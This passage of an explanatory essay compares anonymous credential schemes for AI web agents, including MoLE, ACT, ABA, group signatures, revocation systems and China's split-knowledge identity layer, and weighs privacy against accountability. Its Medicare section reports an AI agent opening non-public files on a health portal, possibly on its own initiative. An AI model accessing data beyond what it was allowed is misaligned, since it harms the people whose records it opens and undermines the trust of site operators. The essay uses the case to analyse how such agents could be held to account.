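Mozilla answers that the low limit applies only at the start, because the shop can raise an agent's balance as it behaves well. That helps a regular customer more than someone who wants to compare boots at twenty unfamiliar shops this afternoon and never return. Attackers can also earn a higher balance by behaving well, and this increases X, which counts everything a client can do before the shop cuts it off. For example, a scraper that reads one page at a time looks well behaved until it has read the whole catalogue.

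How the shop would raise the balance is also unsettled. ACT lets a shop return part of what it charged, but Schlesinger and colleagues write that they haven't yet worked out how ACT's operations correspond to MoLE's updates.

The shop could instead keep two lists, a strict one with a high starting balance and a loose one with a low balance. MoLE already allows different policies for different pages, so a shop might accept only paid accounts at the checkout. But if Alder were the only vendor on the strict list, using that list would reveal its name, just as using a separate issuer for paid accounts would.

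### Finding the bad anchor

Suppose Cedar stops checking its sign-ups, or a thief steals its signing key. Schlesinger and colleagues note that someone with an anchor's key can make unlimited endorsements and start afresh as often as they like at every moderator that trusts the anchor. E in the formula then has no limit. The shop sees many bad visitors with valid endorsements and can't tell which of its anchors to drop.

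Hiding which anchor vouched for an agent is riskier if an anchor is dishonest. Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials* that earlier security models wrongly assumed honest issuers. In their attacks, a corrupt issuer working with one user forges credentials that appear to come from any issuer on the list, and nobody can identify the culprit. They propose a stronger scheme, with an option to encrypt the issuer's name inside every proof so that a designated authority can decrypt it after a fraud. The authority could then identify a dishonest anchor, but it could also see which honest anchors vouched for other agents.

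Mozilla proposes a way to score the anchors without revealing which one vouched for any given agent. Each agent would report its anchor in encrypted form, and the shop would learn only totals. The method comes from Prio, a system for adding up private reports.

It works by splitting each report in two. An agent from Cedar writes its report as (0, 0, 1), with one place each for Alder, Birch and Cedar. It then splits every number into two parts that look random, here in arithmetic mod 10,000:

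| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to server 1 | 2741 | 8106 | 4530 |
| Sent to server 2 | 7259 | 1894 | 5471 |
| Sum, mod 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither server learns anything from its own part. Each adds up the parts it has received from many agents before the two combine their sums. Suppose a month's totals are 6,000 visitors from Alder, 2,000 from Birch and 1,800 from Cedar. Among the visitors the shop judged abusive, the totals are 12, 8 and 900. Half of Cedar's visitors were abusive, compared with less than 0.5% of Alder's or Birch's, so the shop drops Cedar.

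The arithmetic is easier than the safeguards it needs. A spammer from Cedar could report that it came from Alder, so each report has to carry a proof that it matches the endorsement the agent redeemed. The shop decides which visitors count as abusive, so it could submit a single visitor's report as a batch of one and learn that visitor's vendor. The servers would have to refuse small batches. They would also have to stop the shop from submitting 1,000 reports, then resubmitting all but one and comparing the totals. The two servers also need operators who won't collude.

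None of this is specified. The section on anchor feedback in the July architecture draft is a one-line note to discuss Prio and related IETF work on private measurement. But elsewhere in it, Schlesinger and colleagues count on the feedback to encourage moderators to try new anchors. Until the feedback exists, a cautious shop has good reason to accept only a few large vendors it already trusts, which leaves each vendor with fewer others to hide among.

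## The design applied to web agents

MoLE is mainly meant to spare people CAPTCHAs. Anonymous Bot Authentication (ABA), an individual draft by Rescorla and Barnes last updated on 19 July 2026, uses the same parts for automated visitors. Rescorla and Barnes worry that sites will block bots they find inconvenient. If every bot has to identify itself, a housing site can block one that checks its listings for discrimination, and a shop can block one that compares prices. Under ABA, a site can still refuse bots that nobody vouches for, but the credential doesn't help it single out the price-comparison bot.

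### From registration to the boots page

Rescorla and Barnes call their two example bots Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice is Alder's shopping agent and Bob belongs to a small price-comparison website. The boot shop accepts endorsements from Guild, which now acts as an anchor.

1. Alice and Bob each register with Guild. Guild's policy might require a registered company, a domain name, a block of internet addresses or a $100 fee. If they qualify, Guild gives each an endorsement, which is an ordinary document with Guild's digital signature on it. Guild knows who both of them are.
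2. Alice requests the boots page. The shop asks for a credential, and Alice doesn't have one from this shop yet.
3. Alice computes a nullifier from the endorsement, the shop's domain name and the current time window, say today's date. Alice sends it with a zero-knowledge proof that the nullifier comes from a valid endorsement signed by Guild.
4. The shop checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its list. If the nullifier is new, the shop issues an ACT credential with a balance of, say, 500 credits.
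5. Alice requests the page again and presents the credential. The shop deducts a credit and returns the boots page with a replacement credential.

Bob then does the same. The shop now knows that Guild has endorsed two visitors and that neither had redeemed its endorsement there earlier today. It can't tell from the credentials which visitor is Alder's, or whether the next request comes from Alice or Bob. Guild couldn't tell either, even with the shop's records.

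Like ARC's tags, the nullifier repeats if Alice tries to redeem the endorsement at the shop again the same day, but it is different at every site. One endorsement therefore works at any number of sites, which is useful for a bot like Bob that may visit thousands.

Step 3 doesn't currently work with MoLE, because MoLE's Longfellow nullifier leaves out the site's name. Rescorla and Barnes point this out and cite an issue about it on the project's public tracker.

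Alice needs a second credential because the proof in step 3 is so expensive. At the speed reported for Longfellow on a phone, proving the endorsement afresh for 500 requests would take ten minutes and 150 megabytes. If Alice proves it once and then uses ACT, the total comes to about two seconds and 1.3 megabytes, going by Cloudflare's measurements of ACT. (The Longfellow figures are for a driving licence, so an endorsement might well cost less.)

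In ABA's basic form, the proof reveals the anchor, so the shop learns that Guild vouched for Alice. If Alder ran its own anchor, the shop would learn that Alder is the vendor. Rescorla and Barnes say the proof could optionally hide the anchor among several that vet bots in equivalent ways, as long as the shop gives all those anchors' clients the same limit. Without that option, Alder stays hidden only by registering with an anchor that other vendors also use.

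The checks in step 1 suit companies, so Alder might register once and use one endorsement for all ten million of its users, who would then share 500 credits a day at the boot shop. A higher limit would help, and Rescorla and Barnes suggest that a shop could set one for an anchor that specialises in high-traffic bots. But an ACT credential allows only one request at a time, so if each exchange takes 100 milliseconds, Alder's users could make at most 864,000 requests a day at the shop in total. And if the shop withheld the replacement because of the boot thief, it would cut off all of Alder's users.

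So Alder would need a separate endorsement for each user. It would have to either persuade Guild to register shoppers or become an anchor itself. Rescorla and Barnes mention anchors with many subscribers, and the design doesn't rule them out. But as written, ABA fits a crawler better than a personal assistant.

### What changed between April and July

In the first version, from April 2026, Rescorla and Barnes built ABA from Privacy Pass and ARC. Guild would have been an attester, and the shop would have been both the issuer and the site, because ARC requires one party to hold the key for both roles. Alice would have used the same kind of Longfellow proof to get an ARC credential from the shop.

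The July version keeps the registration and the proof, adopts MoLE's terms, and replaces ARC with ACT. It came out three days before the Privacy Pass working group recorded its decision to stop work on ARC. Rescorla and Barnes don't explain the switch. In April they had ruled out BBS signatures for the endorsement, partly because there was no obvious way to make them resist quantum computers, and the working group dropped ARC for much the same reason.

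Bob now has to wait for a replacement credential after each page, so Bob can no longer request 500 pages at once. This is inconvenient for Bob, but Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* lists it among the reasons to prefer ACT, because a site can be sure that nobody is using one credential for many simultaneous requests. The shop can also now cut Alice off until the next time window by withholding the replacement credential.

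Parts of the July text seem out of date on this point. Rescorla and Barnes still write that a site can't build up a reputation for an individual bot from what it observes, so the anchor has to assess bots and pass on the result. That was true of ARC, but a shop that uses ACT can deduct more from a bot's balance when the bot misbehaves. The balance therefore works as a crude reputation that stays with the bot, although the shop never sees it.

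Both versions open with the disclaimer that the draft "has not yet seen significant security analysis". Half of the draft changed after the April version, so any analysis already started on that half would have had to begin again.

### Which of a site's needs the design meets

Mark Nottingham has drawn up a list for the IETF of reasons sites want to authenticate bots. Rescorla and Barnes assess which of these reasons ABA can serve. They deliberately leave some out, because serving every reason on the list would also let a site discriminate against any bot it chose.

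| What the site wants to do | Does ABA allow it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how many requests one bot makes | Yes | The credential runs out |
| Set a condition, such as certification by a third party or payment | Yes | The anchor can check the condition before it endorses a bot |
| Admit or refuse particular bots (allow and deny lists) | In part | The site can choose among anchors, but not among one anchor's clients |
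| Show bots in general a different page from people | In part | The site must be able to tell that the anchor endorses only bots |
| Tell bots from people when it counts its traffic | In part | The same condition applies |
| Show one particular bot a different page | No | The site doesn't know which bot is visiting |
| Audit what a bot has done | No | The site can't link the bot's visits |
| Recognise a service it has hired, such as one that monitors its pages | No | The site would have to know which bot is visiting |

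The entry for allow and deny lists leaves out a discrepancy in the draft. The draft's opening summary puts them among the things ABA doesn't support, but its detailed analysis describes some versions that ABA can handle. Both are defensible. If an anchor endorses only non-profit bots, the boot shop can admit only those bots by putting that anchor on its list. To admit only Bob, the shop would need an anchor whose sole client is Bob, which would leave him with no anonymity. Rescorla and Barnes warn that privacy gets worse as sites ask for finer distinctions.

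A monitoring service hired by the shop has no reason to hide its name, so it could use Web Bot Auth. So could any crawler whose operator wants the good reputation that comes with a known name. A site can accept both Web Bot Auth and anonymous credentials.

The "yes" for volume limits also needs qualification. Rescorla and Barnes note that two bots interested in different sites can collude to exceed their limits. Suppose Alice wants only boots, Bob wants only news, and each site allows 500 requests a day per bot. If they lend each other their endorsements, Alice can make 1,000 requests at the shop and Bob 1,000 at the newspaper. A bot can also register several times if registration is cheap.

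Anonymity also makes some attacks harder to spot. A site that can identify its visitors can see that one bot has failed to log in fifty times with fifty different passwords. Under ABA, the credentials don't show whether those fifty attempts came from one bot or fifty. The site could deduct many credits for each failed login, as Cloudflare has proposed, and it can still check IP addresses.

### Three ways to equip an agent

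In ABA, each bot registers on its own behalf. MoLE describes other arrangements for an assistant that works for a person, and the choice of arrangement affects the user at least as much as the cryptography does.

| | Does the shop learn that an agent is visiting? | Does it learn the vendor? | Who bears the consequences of misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent carries its user's credential | Not from the credential | Not from the credential | The user, whose own access shrinks |
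| The vendor vouches as an anchor | Only if the shop's list contains no anchors that vouch for people | Not if the proof hides the vendor among other anchors | The account behind the agent, and all the vendor's customers if the shop drops the vendor |
| Anchors reserved for agents vouch | Yes | Not if several vendors share the pool and the proof hides the anchor | The agent's own credential; the user's browsing is unaffected |

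An agent that carries its user's credential reveals the least information. Mozilla points out that the shop needn't give the agent any more access than it would give the user. If the agent breaks the shop's rules, the shop lowers the balance in the user's credential without learning who the user is. A user whose agent sends the shop too many requests may therefore lose access in their own browser too. If the shop shares a moderator with other sites, the user may also lose access to those.

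Sharing a credential is also awkward. An ACT credential stops working once it is spent, and only the program that made the request receives the replacement. If the agent runs in Alder's data centre, the copy in the user's browser stops working as soon as the agent opens its first page, and the agent has to send the replacement back before the user can shop. Schlesinger and colleagues also tell clients to keep a credential locked to one context for a while after using it. Otherwise, a site could delay a request in one session and notice that another session had become unable to answer, suggesting that both belonged to the same client. So the user and the agent can't look at boots at the same time unless they have separate credentials, each with its own endorsement.

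This arrangement is easier for an agent built into the user's browser, because the agent can take turns with the user. The MoLE engineers describe this case, with the agent running in the browser or alongside it.

If Alder vouches for its users' agents, each user's agent gets its own endorsement and its own credential at the shop. The shop can then block the boot thief's agent without affecting the thief's other browsing or Alder's other customers. But if enough of Alder's agents misbehave, the shop may remove Alder from its list, and users who did nothing wrong would lose access because they chose Alder's assistant.

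Mozilla says that because sites choose which anchors to accept, they can decide how to treat agents without a separate way to detect them. This conflicts somewhat with hiding the anchor. Suppose the shop's list contains Alder and three VPN companies. When a visitor redeems an endorsement, the shop can't tell whether the visitor is an agent from Alder or a person with a VPN. The shop can refuse Alder altogether, but to accept it and set a special limit for agents, it would need a separate list of AI vendors. That list would hide Alder only if it included other vendors.

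A pool of anchors reserved for agents avoids this by revealing that the client is an agent. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest such a pool to let sites distinguish agents from ordinary browsers, and say it would also work for crawlers that don't act for any particular user. The pool could consist of AI vendors, independent anchors like Guild, or both. Rescorla and Barnes described a similar arrangement in April, in which people and bots would ideally use compatible tokens but have different attesters, policies and limits.

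With such a pool, the shop can set a limit that suits agents, and a misbehaving agent doesn't endanger its user's own access. The shop also knows for certain that it is dealing with an agent, so it can show all agents a different page. For someone who only wants to hide which assistant they use, the pool looks like the best of the three arrangements, provided several vendors join it. Someone who wants to hide from the shop that software is doing the shopping needs an agent that carries their own credential, and must accept responsibility for what it does.

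### A pizza menu and other prototypes

The most concrete prototype is still the one Cloudflare published in October 2025. It has two separate parts, neither of which is a complete agent with an anonymous credential.

One part is a small agent that combines a language model with a remote browser. It opened a test page for a pizzeria and listed the five pizzas on the menu with their prices. Cloudflare also published code for an agent that would complete an order by itself, but its platform couldn't yet run that mode.

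The other part, the ACT voucher with three credits, uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI programs to call tools that run elsewhere. Cloudflare wrote an MCP server with two tools, act-issue to obtain the voucher and act-redeem to spend a credit on the menu. In the walkthrough, Cloudflare's engineers called the tools by hand from a testing program and showed a mock-up of how the exchange might look in a chat application.

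A developer can therefore add anonymous credentials to an agent as a pair of tools, without waiting for browser makers to support them. But this works only with services that offer an MCP server. An assistant that opens the boots page in a browser needs a way to send the credential with an ordinary web request, which MoLE's HTTP draft is meant to provide.

The demonstration also omits the step that matters most for hiding a vendor, which is having someone vouch for the agent before it receives its three credits. Cloudflare says a real server could first ask the agent to log in, contact an internal authentication service or solve a computational puzzle. Logging in or contacting the authentication service could easily reveal the user or the vendor. Because the same server issues and accepts the credential, there is no anchor to conceal. The demonstration shows that ACT's credit accounting works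 through tool calls, but not how ACT would handle thousands of agents or attempts to cheat.

At an IETF meeting the following month, Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring using ACT to limit AI agents' requests, and that Chrome and Firefox were exploring what similar technology could do on the web. Neither Cloudflare nor Google seems to have published results from a trial with agents since.

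The larger effort moved to PACT. In June 2026, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced that they were building it together. According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, it is meant to let sites check that a visitor is either a person or an authorised agent. The list of companies is encouraging because it includes the makers of three major browsers, as well as Shopify, which could switch the system on at once for many of the online shops that use its software. But Gadget Review's *Cloudflare, Chrome, Edge, and Firefox Are Building a Way to Kill CAPTCHAs* noted at the time that PACT had no live implementation, no browser support and no confirmed timeline.

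No site or vendor is publicly known to use anonymous credentials for AI agents in production. Agents that prove anything about themselves to websites today do so by giving a name through Web Bot Auth.

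## Holding an anonymous agent to account

With Web Bot Auth, a site knows which vendor to complain to. Suppose the boot shop accepts anonymous credentials instead, and an agent orders forty pairs on a stolen card. The shop might have any of four remedies, depending on the credential.

The weakest way to hold an anonymous agent to account is a cap on use, which limits what any agent can do before it needs a new credential, whether or not it has misbehaved. Loss of standing affects only the agent that misbehaved, as when the shop withholds ACT's replacement credential. Refusal lets the shop pick out a particular order, even weeks later, and block the agent that placed it without anyone learning whose agent it was. Unmasking means that someone gives the shop or the police a name.

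The designs described so far offer caps and loss of standing, but neither helps if the card's owner complains three weeks later. MoLE's planned anchor scores would show that Cedar sends many bad visitors, but not who sent this one. The shop would need a way to refuse or unmask the agent, and cryptographers were working on both long before AI agents existed.

### Group signatures

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Any member of a group can sign a message on the group's behalf. Anyone who checks the signature learns only that some member signed, but one designated party, the opener, can identify the signer.

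Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), in *Short Group Signatures*, made the idea compact enough for everyday use. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and two more vendors, Dogwood and Elm, form a group. Guild admits the members, and an arbitrator whom none of them controls is the opener. Here is a simplified version, again mod 23:

1. Join. Guild gives each vendor a secret signing key, which includes a membership number: 4 for Alder, 8 for Birch, 3 for Cedar, 12 for Dogwood and 13 for Elm. The arbitrator gets a list of these numbers.
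2. Sign. Cedar's agent encrypts Cedar's number so that only the arbitrator can read it. The arbitrator has the secret 5 and has published 2⁵ mod 23 = 9. The agent picks a random number, 4, and computes 2⁴ mod 23 = 16 and a mask, 9⁴ mod 23 = 6. It multiplies Cedar's 3 by the mask to get 18. It attaches 16 and 18 to its order, with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number belongs to a valid signing key. The proof also covers the text of the order, so nobody can move it to another one.
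3. Verify. The shop checks the proof against a single public key for the whole group. It learns that one of the five vendors signed.
4. Open. The arbitrator raises 16 to its secret power and gets the mask, 16⁵ mod 23 = 6. Then 18 ÷ 6 = 3, which is Cedar.

The arbitrator can recover the mask because 16⁵ and 9⁴ are both 2 raised to the power 4 × 5. If the agent picks 6 as its random number next time, it sends 18 and 9, and the shop can't tell that the same vendor signed both orders.

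In the real scheme, Cedar's key is a pair of numbers, A and x, that satisfy A^(γ + x) = g, where γ is Guild's secret and g is public. A is the membership number, and nobody can make a new pair without γ. BBS signatures grew out of this equation and are named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham. A group signature contains nine values, which took 192 bytes in 2004 at a security level that is too low today, and would take about 336 bytes on a modern curve. That is about the size of a 1-of-n proof for five issuers, but a group signature stays the same size even with five million members.

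Because the members in this example are vendors, opening a signature reveals only a company. Cedar would then have to look in its own logs for the customer who ordered the boots. If the group instead consisted of individual account holders, the arbitrator could identify the thief's account directly, but it could also identify any honest user's account.

### What the definitions promise

Early papers on group signatures described anonymity loosely. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) replaced a long list of overlapping requirements with two games that an attacker must not be able to win.

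In the anonymity game, the attacker has every member's signing key. It picks two members and a message, and a challenger signs the message with one of their keys, chosen at random. The attacker then guesses which member's key it was. It may ask the opener to identify the signer of any other signature. The scheme is anonymous if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than random guessing.

In the traceability game, some members pool their keys and steal the opener's key. They win if they can make a valid signature that opens to nobody or to a member outside their coalition. The game also covers framing, because Birch and Dogwood would win if they could sign an order that opened to Cedar.

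Boneh and colleagues' scheme meets a weaker version of the anonymity test, in which the attacker can't have other signatures opened. They consider this reasonable because access to the opener will probably be tightly controlled. That is less reassuring in the boot shop's case, because the shop gets signatures opened by filing complaints, and a dishonest shop could file as many as the arbitrator will accept.

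Guild must also be trusted, because in the 2003 model it generates everyone's keys and could sign as Cedar. Boneh and colleagues describe a fix in which Cedar chooses part of its own key and keeps that part secret from Guild. The arbitrator might also lie about what it found. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out a model in which the issuer and the opener (here, the arbitrator) are separate, and the opener must give a proof of its answer that others can check. The arbitrator then couldn't blame Cedar for an order that Alder's agent had placed.

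Group signatures of this kind share ARC's weakness against quantum computers. Anyone who could work out the 5 from the published 9 could open every signature the shop had stored.

### Splitting the opener's key

An arbitrator with the whole key can open any signature in secret. The group can prevent this by dividing the key among three parties so that any two of them can open a signature together but none can alone.

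The scheme hides the 5 as the height of a straight line at position 0. The three parties get the shares 4, 3 and 2, which are the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the 5, but one share alone is useless because a line through a single point can have any height at 0.

To open the order from Cedar's agent, the first party raises 16 to its share and gets 16⁴ mod 23 = 9. The second gets 16³ mod 23 = 2. Because 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, they square the first result and divide by the second to get the mask, 9² ÷ 2 mod 23 = 6. Then 18 ÷ 6 gives Cedar's number as before. Neither party has seen the other's share or reconstructed the key, 5. They can also generate the shares jointly at the start, so nobody ever holds the whole key.

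The three parties might be a consumer group, a trade association and a data-protection regulator. If one is offline or refuses to cooperate, the other two can still open the signature, but any two that collude can open every signature.

### Computer chips that sign anonymously

Schemes related to group signatures have been in computer hardware for two decades. The motivation, according to Boneh and colleagues, is that a PC's security chip can prove to a bank what software the PC is running, but an ordinary signature would also identify the chip, and therefore the PC.

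Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, solves this for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many PCs. The chip proves that it holds a certified secret, much as a group member does, but there is no opener. The chip can also give each site a pseudonym, which it calculates by raising a number derived from the site's name to the power of its secret. For a chip with the secret 6, the pseudonym might be 2⁶ mod 23 = 18 at the boot shop and 8⁶ mod 23 = 13 at the newspaper. If someone extracts the secret and publishes it, every site can calculate that chip's pseudonym and refuse it. Sites can't do this if a thief uses the chip without extracting the secret, because there is no published secret to calculate from.

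Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), from 2007, fills this gap. Each signature contains a random number and the result of raising that number to the power of the chip's secret. For example, a chip with the secret 6 could send 3 and 3⁶ mod 23 = 16. If the chip misbehaves, the site can have that pair added to a revocation list. Every chip must then prove that its own secret doesn't turn 3 into 16. A chip with the secret 4 can do this, since 3⁴ mod 23 = 12, but the culprit can't. Nobody, including Intel, learns which chip it was. Intel used EPID to vouch for protected areas of its processors and retired that service in 2025.

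A long list is a problem because each entry needs its own proof. At about 160 bytes per proof, a list of 10,000 offenders would add 1.6 megabytes to every signature, and the client would also have to download the list. A shop that added 30 offenders a day would have a list that long within a year. An agent could reduce this overhead by proving once a day that it is not on the list and using ACT for the rest of its requests.

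Boneh and colleagues avoid long signatures in a different way. When Guild expels a member, it publishes that member's key, and everyone else uses it to update their own key and the group's public key, which the expelled member can't do. However, every shop has to get the update at the same moment, because anyone who sees the published key can use it to fool a shop that hasn't updated yet.

Other researchers have proposed sending the revocation list only to the shops. Members then do no extra work, but the shop must test each signature against every entry. With 10,000 entries and a million signatures an hour, that is ten billion tests an hour. These burdens would be small for a group of five vendors, which could never expel more than five members, but they become a problem when each user is a member.

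### Blocking without unmasking

Nymble and BLAC, two research systems from 2007, were designed to let sites block anonymous people. Both could work for agents.

Nymble relies on two managers that must not collude. The first knows who the agent is and gives it a pseudonym. The second sees only the pseudonym and issues a day's tickets for the boot shop, one for every few minutes. The tickets come from a chain of secrets, each of which is the hash of the one before. If the shop complains about an agent's tenth ticket, the second manager gives the shop the next secret in the chain. The shop can then compute the agent's remaining tickets for the day and refuse them. It can't compute the first nine because it can't reverse a hash.

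Once a shop complains about an agent, it can link that agent's visits for the rest of the day, so a dishonest shop could complain about an honest agent just to track it. To guard against this, the Nymble client checks the shop's blocklist before showing a ticket and leaves if it is listed. Nymble does not address the stolen card, because three weeks later the thief has new tickets.

BLAC has no managers who could link an agent's visits. As with EPID, the client proves that it didn't produce any of the entries on the shop's blocklist. Honest agents stay unlinkable and a block can last for years, but the client must provide a proof for every entry on every visit.

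SyRA, a more recent scheme, gives each person one permanent pseudonym per site, derived from an existing form of identification. Checking the blocklist then takes a single lookup, however many offenders are on it. The shop can also link all of an honest user's visits, but other sites can't add their records to the shop's because they see different pseudonyms. Porcelli suggests a pseudonym for each site and period, so a site could link visits within a period but not across periods.

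| | Can the shop link an honest agent's visits? | How long can a block last? | What does a block cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nymble | Only while one ticket is current | Until the day's tickets expire | A lookup, plus trust in two managers |
| BLAC or EPID | No | As long as the shop keeps the entry | One more proof for every client |
| SyRA | Always | Permanently | A lookup |
| Pseudonym per site and day | Within a day | Until the day ends | A lookup |

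Porcelli notes that Nymble and SyRA both assume there is already a credential and don't specify where a website would get it. In MoLE's terms, an anchor would have to supply that credential.

Blocking also works differently for agents than for people. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nothing can enforce a single instance unless the identity depends on a piece of hardware. The shop therefore blocks a credential, and the same agent can return with another. If a new Cedar account costs ten cents, the boot thief can get around even a permanent block for that amount.

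### China's agent-identity layer

Few proposals for AI agents use any of these tools, and most name the agent instead. *How to Count AIs* (2026), for example, describes investigators tracing a token back through a chain of delegations to a legal entity (an "A-corp") and the human behind it.

The largest exception is a Chinese government system that He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They helped build the system or work for institutions involved in it. They report that it was complete and in internal testing, with a public launch scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, but give no figures on its use.

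The system relies on what they call split-knowledge binding. Two government bodies each hold half of the link between an agent and a person:

1. The user opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), which sends them to the Ministry of Public Security for an identity check that includes a face scan. The ministry tells SIC that the person is real and gives it a reference number, but no name. Any other organisation would get a different number for the same person.
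2. The user links an agent. The agent creates a key pair, and SIC records which reference number the public key belongs to. It issues a credential that says a verified person stands behind the agent.
3. When a site asks for proof, the agent derives a fresh one from its credential. The site learns that the credential is valid, and keeps the proof.
4. To trace the agent, a legal authority orders SIC to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to turn it into a name.

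The ministry knows who the person is and SIC knows which agents they have, but neither knows both. The arrangement is similar for companies, except that a business registry checks their identity.

Unlike a group signature with a split key, this arrangement has no mathematical barrier to an improper trace, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone, and no technical measure makes it follow the rules. Each body can log its own part of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to see the whole, and the system never notifies the person traced.

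It also offers weaker privacy against sites than ABA or MoLE. Each agent has a permanent public address, so shops can compare records and follow the agent across the web, although they can't identify its owner from the address. SIC can group all of one person's agents, also without naming the person.

The shop can block one agent, but the thief can link another without a new face scan. SIC can cut off all of a person's agents at once without identifying them, but only when authorised government agencies ask it to. He and colleagues call this a "pseudonymous kill switch" and say it isn't settled which agencies may use it or how anyone could appeal.

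### An agent on a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Suppose the portal had required a credential, the agent had shown one, and staff found the access in their logs a week later. Suppose also that OpenAI belonged to whatever group or list the credential system used, and that nothing outside the credential revealed the agent's vendor.

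| Scheme | What the portal could have learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The name of OpenAI, or of the platform hosting the agent | Its own log |
| Blind-signed tokens from a shared issuer | That the issuer had signed a token for somebody | Its own log |
| MoLE with a hidden anchor | That one of its accepted anchors had vouched for somebody | Its own log |
| Nymble | Nothing more, because the tickets had expired | Nobody |
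| BLAC or EPID | Nothing more, but it could refuse the same credential in future | Nobody |
| SyRA | What else the same credential holder had opened on the portal | Its own log |
| Group signature with vendors as members | That OpenAI's key had signed the request | The opener |
| The same, with a split key | The same | Any two of the three key holders |
| Split-knowledge binding | The person or company that had linked the agent, if the authority passed the name on | A legal authority, after orders to two agencies |

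A cap would have done little in this case, because opening a few files takes only a few requests. Withholding a replacement credential would have come a week too late.

The portal's staff would probably first want to know how much the agent had seen, including whether it had opened other files on other days. If the agent had a lasting pseudonym, they could check this in the portal's own log. Under BLAC or MoLE, they couldn't tell from the credentials whether one agent had opened ten files or ten agents had opened one each. With a group signature, they could have the signer of each request revealed, but if the group's members were vendors, they would learn only that OpenAI's key had signed all ten.

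It also matters whom a scheme names. If a user asked an ordinary question and the agent went into the files on its own initiative, the portal needs to reach the vendor, which can fix the agent. Split-knowledge binding would name the user instead, because the vendor has no role in the binding. If the user had asked for the files, the vendor's name would be only the first step toward finding the user. If OpenAI was running the agent for itself, there was no user to find.

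The portal could also do without an opener and write to every vendor on its list. A vendor that runs its agents in the cloud could search its logs for the files. But a vendor may have deleted its logs or may deny involvement, and the portal would have no proof. If the agent ran on a user's own computer, the vendor may have no logs.

The case also crosses a border, because OpenAI is an American company. He and colleagues expect countries with strong courts to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, so that agent identities stop working at those borders. Australia and the United States might well cooperate, but a group that wanted members everywhere would have to decide which countries' court orders its opener would obey.

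### Should anyone be able to open?

The objection to an opener is that it can identify innocent users as easily as guilty ones. A government could demand the name behind every visit to a newspaper's or an abortion clinic's website. Anyone who stole the opener's key could open years of past signatures undetected. Some designs make a wrongful opening more harmful. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) notes that when signatures are linkable, opening one reveals who made all the others linked to it.

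Security researchers have long made similar arguments against giving governments a way into encrypted messages. He and colleagues respond to three of them. They say that splitting the link so that two agencies each hold part of it removes the single target for thieves, which seems right. They say they can only partly answer the objection that such systems add dangerous complexity. They admit they have no technical answer to the objection that building a tracing system makes tracing normal.

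They argue for keeping a way to trace agents mainly because victims need someone to hold liable. A site can watch an agent closely, damage its reputation or block its next attempt, but none of this compensates the person whose card it used. They write that a system in which nobody could ever trace an agent would provide "immunity", and add that no major country allows anonymous payments or contracts online at scale.

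That argument is fair for orders and medical records but much weaker for comparing boots, which creates no contract and harms nobody. He and colleagues' own system lets each site decide whether to ask for proof, so a shop could let agents browse anonymously and require an openable signature only at the checkout. The risk is that sites will ask for a signature on every page, since asking takes little effort and the signature might be useful later.

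If there is to be an opener, a split key offers better protection than two agencies of one government. He and colleagues concede that a split key is harder to abuse, but object that managing such keys across a whole country is difficult, that a trace fails if too few key holders take part, and that the state would appoint the key holders anyway. But a group of vendors could choose key holders in three different countries. He and colleagues also favor two agencies because orders to them leave a paper trail, but key holders can keep records too.

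Cryptographers have limited the opener's power further with group signatures that require a second key to open, specific to each message and held by another authority. If agents signed the address of each file they requested, a court could release the keys for the Medicare files alone. The opener could then identify only the agents that had requested those files.

An opener that can name only vendors is also much less dangerous than one that can name people. A government that forced it to open a visit to the clinic's website would learn that the agent was Alder's. To find the user, the government would still need Alder's logs, which it could have demanded without any opener.

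## How large the crowd is and how a site can shrink it

Suppose the boot shop accepts endorsements from Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, and the proof perfectly hides which of them vouched for an agent. If Alder's agents make 60% of the requests, the shop's operator can still guess "Alder" and be right 60% of the time. No cryptography can lower that figure, because the operator knew it before the agent arrived.

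Schlesinger and colleagues point out that an anchor hides only among the anchors on the shop's list. Ten million clients hide a user better than ten thousand do, but they don't hide the anchor any better. If one vendor sends most of the traffic, the anchor has less protection than the length of the list suggests.

### Measuring the crowd

Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, takes the shares into account. For vendors with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

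H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

and its unit is the bit. If the other four vendors have 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the requests, the sum comes to about 1.67 bits:

| | Share, p | log₂(1/p) | p × log₂(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Birch | 20% | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| Cedar | 10% | 3.32 | 0.33 |
| Dogwood | 5% | 4.32 | 0.22 |
| Elm | 5% | 4.32 | 0.22 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.67 |

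On average, nobody can identify the vendor with fewer yes-or-no questions than the entropy, so here it takes at least 1.67.

The effective set size, 2 to the power H, converts this back into a number of vendors. Here it is about 3.2, so the five vendors leave as much uncertainty as 3.2 equally busy ones would. The best-guess probability is the largest share, 60%.

These measures can disagree:

| Vendors' shares | Entropy | Effective set size | Best guess |
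|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 20% each | 2.32 bits | 5.0 | 20% |
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% | 1.67 bits | 3.2 | 60% |
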